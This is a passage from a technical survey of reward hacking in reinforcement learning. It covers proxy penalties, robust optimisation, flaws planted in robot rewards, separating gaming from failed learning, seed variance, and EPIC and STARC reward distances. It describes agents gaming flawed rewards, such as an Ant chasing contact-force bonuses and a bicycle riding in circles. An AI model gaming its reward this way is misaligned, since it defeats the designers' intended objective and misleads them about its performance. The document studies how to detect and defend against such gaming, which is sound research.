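| Modest improvement | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 9.25 | 2.5 |
| Exploiting the proxy | 4 | 10 | −2 | 34 | −20 |

The exploiting policy becomes the best of the three once the rewards are more than 1.75 times their original size. Recalculating $\lambda$ from the new standard deviation restores the original order. The danger therefore comes from keeping a hand-tuned coefficient after the reward scale changes.

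A running normaliser can cause the same problem if it divides the proxy but not the penalty. In the earlier example of a robot that suddenly learns to stay upright, a fixed penalty would become about eight times as strong relative to the reward, then lose about half that strength as training continued.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, with five seeds per setting. The table shows the median true reward, which is in thousands for traffic and insulin.

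| | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy with the penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training with the penalty improved on the base policy by about 85% as much as training on the true reward did in the traffic and insulin tasks, but by only 11% as much in the pandemic task. These results are for the best of several penalty weights, chosen using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have in practice. Penalising differences in actions instead of visits did not improve on the base policy in the insulin task, because slightly smaller doses at every step can lead to very different glucose levels.

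### Guarding against the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* builds on this definition by considering every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. This leads to the objective

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]^2}$$

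in which $\hat R$ is the proxy after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation under the reference policy, the counterpart of Laidlaw and colleagues' base policy. The scale of the original proxy therefore drops out. In the example above, the modest policy scores 0.35 and the exploiting one −2.3, whatever the rewards were multiplied by. Unlike VecNormalize, the algorithm estimates the mean and standard deviation before training, from a policy that doesn't change, so they do not drift as the agent improves.

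Subtracting the mean is safe here only because the theory assumes tasks that never end.

The user still has to supply $r$. The penalty has about half the weight of the proxy term at $r = 0.9$, and more than three times the weight at $r = 0.3$. The experiments used 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for insulin, the values that gave the best worst-case return in a search. Policies trained this way had better worst-case returns than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty, and similar true returns.

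Part of the difference came from how accurately the algorithms estimated state visits. Both use a second network to estimate how much more often the agent visits a state than the reference policy does. In Laidlaw and colleagues' code, this network received too few updates to identify some states that the reference policy never visits, and the agent still visited them. Training the network more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits, even with the original penalty.

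### Flaws planted in robot tasks

Most evidence on proxy rewards comes from gridworlds or from tasks such as traffic control. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added flaws to the rewards of three MuJoCo tasks. The flaws imitate a button that tampers with the reward and two kinds of sensor failure.

| | What triggers the bonus | Size of the bonus |
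|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm that moves to a target | The arm's tip stays in a small fixed region for 15 steps | 50, once |
| Ant | Speed above 3.5 and contact force above 400 | 10 times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | Speed above 6 and front tip below −0.23 metres | 1 per millimetre below zero |

Ant's bonus is at least 4,000 for a single step, while its ordinary reward at that speed would be less than 5. HalfCheetah's bonus is at least 230, while its ordinary reward is about 6. Random movement rarely triggers any of the three bonuses. On Reacher, TD3 consistently found the bonus when the target happened to lie inside the special region.

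Their defence treats every surprising experience as a possible source of gaming. The agent first learns a reward model and a critic from random movement, which almost never triggers the bonus. When a later reward differs from the model's prediction by more than a threshold, the algorithm trains two copies of the agent for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. It then uses the current reward model and critic to estimate each copy's return. If the copy trained with the new experience has the lower estimated return, the algorithm discards that experience and restarts the episode.

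With ten seeds per task, agents trained this way did about as well on the intended task as agents trained without the planted bonus. Training took between 1.8 and 4.2 times as long as with ordinary TD3. The threshold for triggering a check is in units of reward, so it depends on the reward scale. Opryshko and colleagues set it to 2 for Ant and HalfCheetah. If a wrapper multiplied HalfCheetah's rewards by 0.005, the smallest bonus would be about 1.15, which is below the threshold, and would no longer trigger a check.

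A simpler method worked almost as well on these robots. Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model after the random phase and let TD3 train on its predictions, with no checks. On average, this matched training on the true reward in all three tasks. Most of the protection seems to come from using a reward model that had never learned about the bonus. But the frozen model is also a proxy, and in one Ant run the agent exploited its errors. The predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed.

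Neither defence would catch a flaw that shows up in the early data. For example, the bonus for riding towards the goal sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle in circles, and random riding earns that bonus from the start. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the similar case of a racing boat that collects boosts instead of following the track.

They also checked whether a penalty for deviating from a safe policy could have done the same in four grid worlds, by looking for a penalty weight that would rank the intended policy above both the safe policy and the hacking one. On one task no such weight existed in any of the ten seeds, and on another it existed in 40% to 100% of them, depending on how they constructed the policies. If the intended policy differs from the safe one about as much as the hacking policy does, a penalty strong enough to prevent hacking also prevents improvement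 over the safe policy.

### Gaming and failed learning

On Ant, TD3 agents trained with the planted bonus got a lower return in evaluation than agents trained without it. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that chasing high contact forces is brittle and does not lead to stable policies. Such a run may not count as gaming if it also scores badly on its own training reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) supports this view, since it defines reward hacking as an "effective but unintended way to obtain reward". Similarly, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a rising reward as the typical symptom of hacking, and unstable or impossible learning as the symptom of a fault in the observations.

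The objection is right about runs in which the training return never rose. A Hopper that falls after every few steps isn't exploiting anything, however strangely it moves. But "badly" depends on the comparison, since a return can be poor compared with the best available and still be much higher than what the agent earned before.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) shows this with a small teaching task in which falling into a pit ends the episode. The pit becomes the best destination only if its reward exceeds 7.774. At a reward of 20, the best policy was to head for the nearest pit, and Q-learning learned this policy with all ten random seeds. At a reward of 5, agents also went to the pit, although avoiding it would have earned more. The authors first took this for reward hacking, then decided it was a failure of optimisation.

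However, the agent at a reward of 5 may also have been hacking under Opryshko and colleagues' definition. They apply the idea of a hackable pair to a single update, which counts as hacking if it raises the training return and lowers the intended return. An agent that wanders at first and then learns to jump into the pit could fit this definition, even if a better policy was available. The robot arm that flipped its brick over instead of stacking it may fit it too.

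The two accounts concern different questions: whether the agent exploited the reward, and whether the reward made the bad behaviour optimal. The first depends on how the agent's returns changed during training, and the second on what the intended behaviour would have earned. With a pit reward of 5, the intended behaviour would have earned more than the bad behaviour, so better training can fix the problem, but with a pit reward of 20 it would not have earned more, so better training would not fix it. A low score relative to the optimum shows that the agent failed to learn the best behaviour, but a flaw in the reward may have caused that failure.

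The comparison also has to use the quantity that the algorithm maximises. If it used only the task reward, two earlier examples would look like failures to learn: the two-legged walker that could collect entropy without making progress, and the robot that takes a risky shortcut because its penalty for falling is clipped.

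## How can one tell whether a setting changed the objective or only the learning?

On a small enough task, a researcher can compute the best policy for a reward and compare it with the policy that training produced, as *Q-Learning Lab* does for the agent that heads for the pit. Nobody can compute the best policy for a simulated humanoid, so researchers have to rely on the policies that training finds.

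Training an agent under each setting and comparing its behaviour is not enough to tell whether the objective changed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that bad behaviour can come either from the reward or from an algorithm that failed to optimise it. Good behaviour can also hide a mistake in the reward. Suppose the designer prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the written reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The agent goes to A either way, and the mistake shows only if A becomes unreachable.

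### Scoring both policies under both rewards

Suppose settings A and B produce robots that behave differently. A researcher can score a trained policy from each setting under both training rewards. If A's policy scores higher than B's under B's reward, B's training run stopped short of the best behaviour for its reward. If each policy scores higher than the other under its own reward, the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so they form a hackable pair.

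The scores need a fixed formula. The logged normalised return is unsuitable because its divisor changes during training. The researcher can instead freeze the divisor at its final value, apply the clipping limit, and convert the result back to the task's units. The score should use the algorithm's own discount factor and, for SAC, include the entropy bonus.

These scores only diagnose training. Judging the behaviour also requires the task reward and measures independent of it, such as distance walked, falls per hour or joint angles. Bora's robot with the twisted waist had a higher reward and fewer falls than the corrected one, and only the waist angle revealed the fault. Logging each reward term separately also helps, as does logging the share of steps on which clipping changed the reward. If clipping never changed a reward during a run, it cannot explain that run's behaviour.

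Further training runs can narrow down the cause. The first divides rewards by a constant, the running normaliser's final divisor, and keeps the clipping. If the difference in behaviour disappears, the changing scale was responsible. If it remains, the next run also removes the clipping. For PPO without an entropy bonus, dividing by a constant cannot change the objective, so any remaining difference from training on the raw reward comes from learning.

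The researcher can also train for longer, or start one setting's training from the other setting's policy.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| One policy scores higher under both rewards | The other run failed to learn the better behaviour |
| Each policy scores higher under its own reward | The settings rank the two behaviours differently |
| The difference disappears with longer training | One setting learns more slowly |
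| A run that starts from the other setting's policy keeps it, and that policy scores higher | The run from scratch got stuck before finding it |
| A run that starts from the other setting's policy abandons it, and the training return rises | The reward favours the new behaviour |
| The run abandons it, and the training return falls | Training is unstable |

A run that starts from another policy needs that policy's observation statistics as well as its network. It also needs a critic that has already learned values under the new reward, because an untrained critic could move the robot away from a good policy in the first few updates.

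### A robot that takes the shortcut

In a hypothetical example, a robot crosses a room, earning small rewards for progress and losing 100 if it falls. Agents trained with VecNormalize take a shortcut over loose boards, while those trained with a constant divisor and no clipping take the long way round. When training ends, VecNormalize is dividing rewards by 4, so a fall becomes −25, which clipping changes to −10. On the original scale, that is a penalty of 40 instead of 100. The table leaves out discounting.

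| | Progress reward per crossing | Crossings with a fall | Total under the task reward | Total under the clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way | 20 | 1% | 19 | 19.6 |
| Shortcut | 25 | 10% | 15 | 21 |

Each policy scores higher than the other under the reward it trained on. The shortcut gains 5 in progress, but its extra falls subtract 9 under the task reward and only 3.6 after clipping. Since falls are rare and carry a large penalty, the researcher needs a few hundred crossings per policy to measure these totals reliably.

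Suppose the robot still takes the shortcut when a constant 4 replaces the running divisor, but takes the long way without clipping. Suppose also that a clipped run starting from the long-way policy switches to the shortcut, and its training return rises from 19.6 to 21. These results suggest that clipping changed the objective. Raising the clipping limit from 10 to 25 would help, but more training would not.

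If the VecNormalize agents had instead stood still and earned nothing, their behaviour could not have been optimal, because the long-way policy would earn 19.6 under their own reward. If a run that started from the long-way policy kept crossing the room, the difficulty would be discovering how to cross, and the researcher should look at exploration or the critic rather than the clipping limit.

### When the test itself is wrong

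This procedure relies on accurate measurements, and Bora describes two errors that do not shrink with more data. In one training stage, the simulated humanoid was supposed to lift a foot. The training logs showed a foot-height score of 61% to 69% of the target, but the policy did not lift the foot at all once Bora switched off its exploration noise. The noise varied the ankle's target angle by about 40 degrees, compared with about 6 degrees at the hips. This tipped the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass while it still carried about 360 newtons. To correct these errors, Bora tested the policy without noise and counted height only while the force on the foot was below 1 newton.

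Some settings, such as the reward scale in SAC at a fixed temperature, change how random the policy's actions are. Scores from noisy training episodes then mix changes in the underlying behaviour with changes in the noise. Researchers should measure behaviour without the noise, but keep it when scoring SAC's own objective, which includes the policy's randomness.

Bora's other error came from a test of how well the robot withstands pushes. The test reset all the robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed them. From one side, a push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of the robots, while a push of 2.0 knocked over only 50%. Because the robots had started walking at the same moment, each push hit them all at the same point in their stride. Adding more robots would only have made the result for that point more precise.

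Bora then pushed each robot at a random time within a one-second window, which is longer than a full step cycle. Stronger pushes now caused more falls. The table gives the percentage of 32 robots that fell, pooled over four directions.

| Push (metres per second) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls while walking | 3 | 27 | 35 | 47 |
| Falls while standing | 10 | 38 | 44 | 62 |

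An apparent weakness on one side of the robot also disappeared. The same error in a comparison of two reward settings could make one robot look more robust only because its stride was slightly faster.

Bora found a simpler mistake in how the test summarised its results. It reported the strongest push that caused no falls in at least one direction. This looked like a claim about every direction, but 38% of the robots fell when pushed from another. Errors like these could occur in any test with synchronised starts or noisy actions.

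### How much identical runs differ

Two agents trained with the same settings can behave differently, even when the tests are accurate. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks, varying only the random seed. PPO runs lasted ten million steps and SAC runs one million. They scored each run by its average return over all of training, and measured the spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile runs, as a percentage of the task's score range.

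The spread averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC over 21 tasks on which these and two other algorithms all made reasonable progress. On a task where a two-legged walker has to stand, PPO's runs scored from about 200 to 900 out of 1,000. On a task where the agent has to swing a pendulum upright, about 30% of PPO's runs failed.

The usual error bars can hide this. The standard error measures uncertainty about the average, so it shrinks as runs are added, however much the runs differ. The standard deviation doesn't shrink this way, but it describes the spread poorly when runs either succeed or fail. On the pendulum task, the range within one standard deviation of PPO's average left out the failed runs. Only about 32% of the sets of 100 runs were consistent with a normal distribution.

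Tanaka and Mahmood tested normalisation inside the networks, which helped PPO but not SAC. They did not vary reward or observation normalisation, so their results are no evidence on whether VecNormalize makes runs more consistent. They also compared median scores, because runs also become more alike when they all fail.

These results are a problem for the many comparisons of reward settings that use three to ten runs. If 30% of runs fail, three runs will include no failures 34% of the time, and five runs 17% of the time. If a researcher compares two settings that both have this failure rate, with five runs each, the number of failures will differ by two or more about 30% of the time. When that happens, if a successful run scores 800 and a failed one zero, the averages will be at least 320 apart even though the settings are equally good. To detect reliably that a setting cuts the failure rate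 from 30% to 10%, the researcher would need about 60 runs per setting. Engstrom and colleagues trained 80 or more agents per entry, so their results are much stronger evidence than most.

Scoring policies under both rewards needs fewer training runs because it can answer a narrower question. If one policy reliably earns more than another under a given reward, the other is not optimal for that reward. Estimating how often a setting leads to the worse policy requires averaging over many runs. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting every learning curve, instead of a mean with a shaded band, when there are as few as five runs.

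### Comparing two rewards without training

Random variation between training runs would not matter if one could compare the rewards directly. Gleave and colleagues introduced a measure for this called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison). It first removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

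where $S$, $S'$ and $A$ are states and actions drawn at random. If $R$ includes a shaping term, its potentials cancel in this formula, so the shaped and unshaped rewards give the same result. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a sample of steps. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it does not change the correlation, so EPIC treats those changes as equivalent too.

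On a simple task in which a point moves along a line, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds. Gleave and colleagues estimated that training PPO on the same rewards would take over four hours, even with only three seeds. A small EPIC distance also limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, but the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a typical reward of 1, it is at least 1,600 times the distance. A steady reward of 1 gives a discounted return of only 100, so the limit is not useful once the distance exceeds about 0.06.

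The measured distance also depends on which steps the sample contains. Gleave and colleagues built a reward that matched the true one everywhere except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. Its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 in a sample of random movement and 0.00005 in a sample from an expert. Yet agents trained on it scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. A sample that mixed random and expert actions included steps near that spot and gave a distance of 0.397. Clipping a penalty for falling would likewise look harmless in a sample without falls.

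*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises another objection to EPIC. EPIC's formula pairs states at random, so it uses the reward for transitions that no robot could make, where a learned reward may be inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that take the environment into account. One of them starts from a fixed policy, such as random actions, and computes

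$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V(S')\big] - V(s)$$

where $S'$ is now a state that can actually follow from the action, and $V$ is the fixed policy's value under $R$. This is the advantage of the action. The method divides each reward's advantages by their overall size and measures how far apart the two sets are.

For finite tasks, Skalse and colleagues prove that the STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically. They also prove that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss and that a large distance guarantees a large one, relative to the range of returns available. EPIC doesn't guarantee that a large distance means a large loss, since it can give a positive distance to rewards that rank every policy the same way. In a test on 49,152 pairs of random rewards, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the loss from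 optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

Estimates for robots are less reliable. On Reacher, a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less valuable target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These distances are in the right order, so a researcher could still use the method by including a shaped copy and treating its distance as zero.

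Both measures compare fixed functions of the state, the action and the next state. Several library operations don't fit that description, or have effects that the distance does not measure.

| Change to the reward | Distance | What the distance can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive constant | 0 | The best policy changes in SAC at a fixed temperature |
| Running normalisation without clipping | 0 between any two frozen versions | The scale drifts during training |
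| Clipping | Above 0 if the sample contains clipped rewards | Rare penalties and bonuses that the sample lacks |
| Constant bonus per step | 0 with EPIC as usually computed | The bonus favours longer episodes |
| Entropy bonus | Neither measure applies | The bonus depends on the policy's probabilities |

EPIC can detect a constant bonus if the researcher represents the end of an episode as an extra state with no reward and includes that state in the sample. STARC detects it if the researcher computes the value estimates with no reward after a fall.

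These distances compare two rewards, but the intended objective is rarely available as a formula. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes comparing the reward with a person's judgement instead. Its trajectory alignment coefficient measures how well the reward's ranking of a set of behaviours agrees with the person's. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people who used the coefficient while tuning rewards produced policies that succeeded more often and reported 30% lower mental workload.

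The choice of behaviours to rank also matters. In the example of the robot crossing a room, the task reward and the clipped reward both rank a successful shortcut first, the long way second and a fall last. To detect the difference between the rewards, the person would have to compare always taking the long way with taking a shortcut that ends in a fall one time in ten. The coefficient allows this comparison because it can rank probability distributions over behaviours as well as single recordings.
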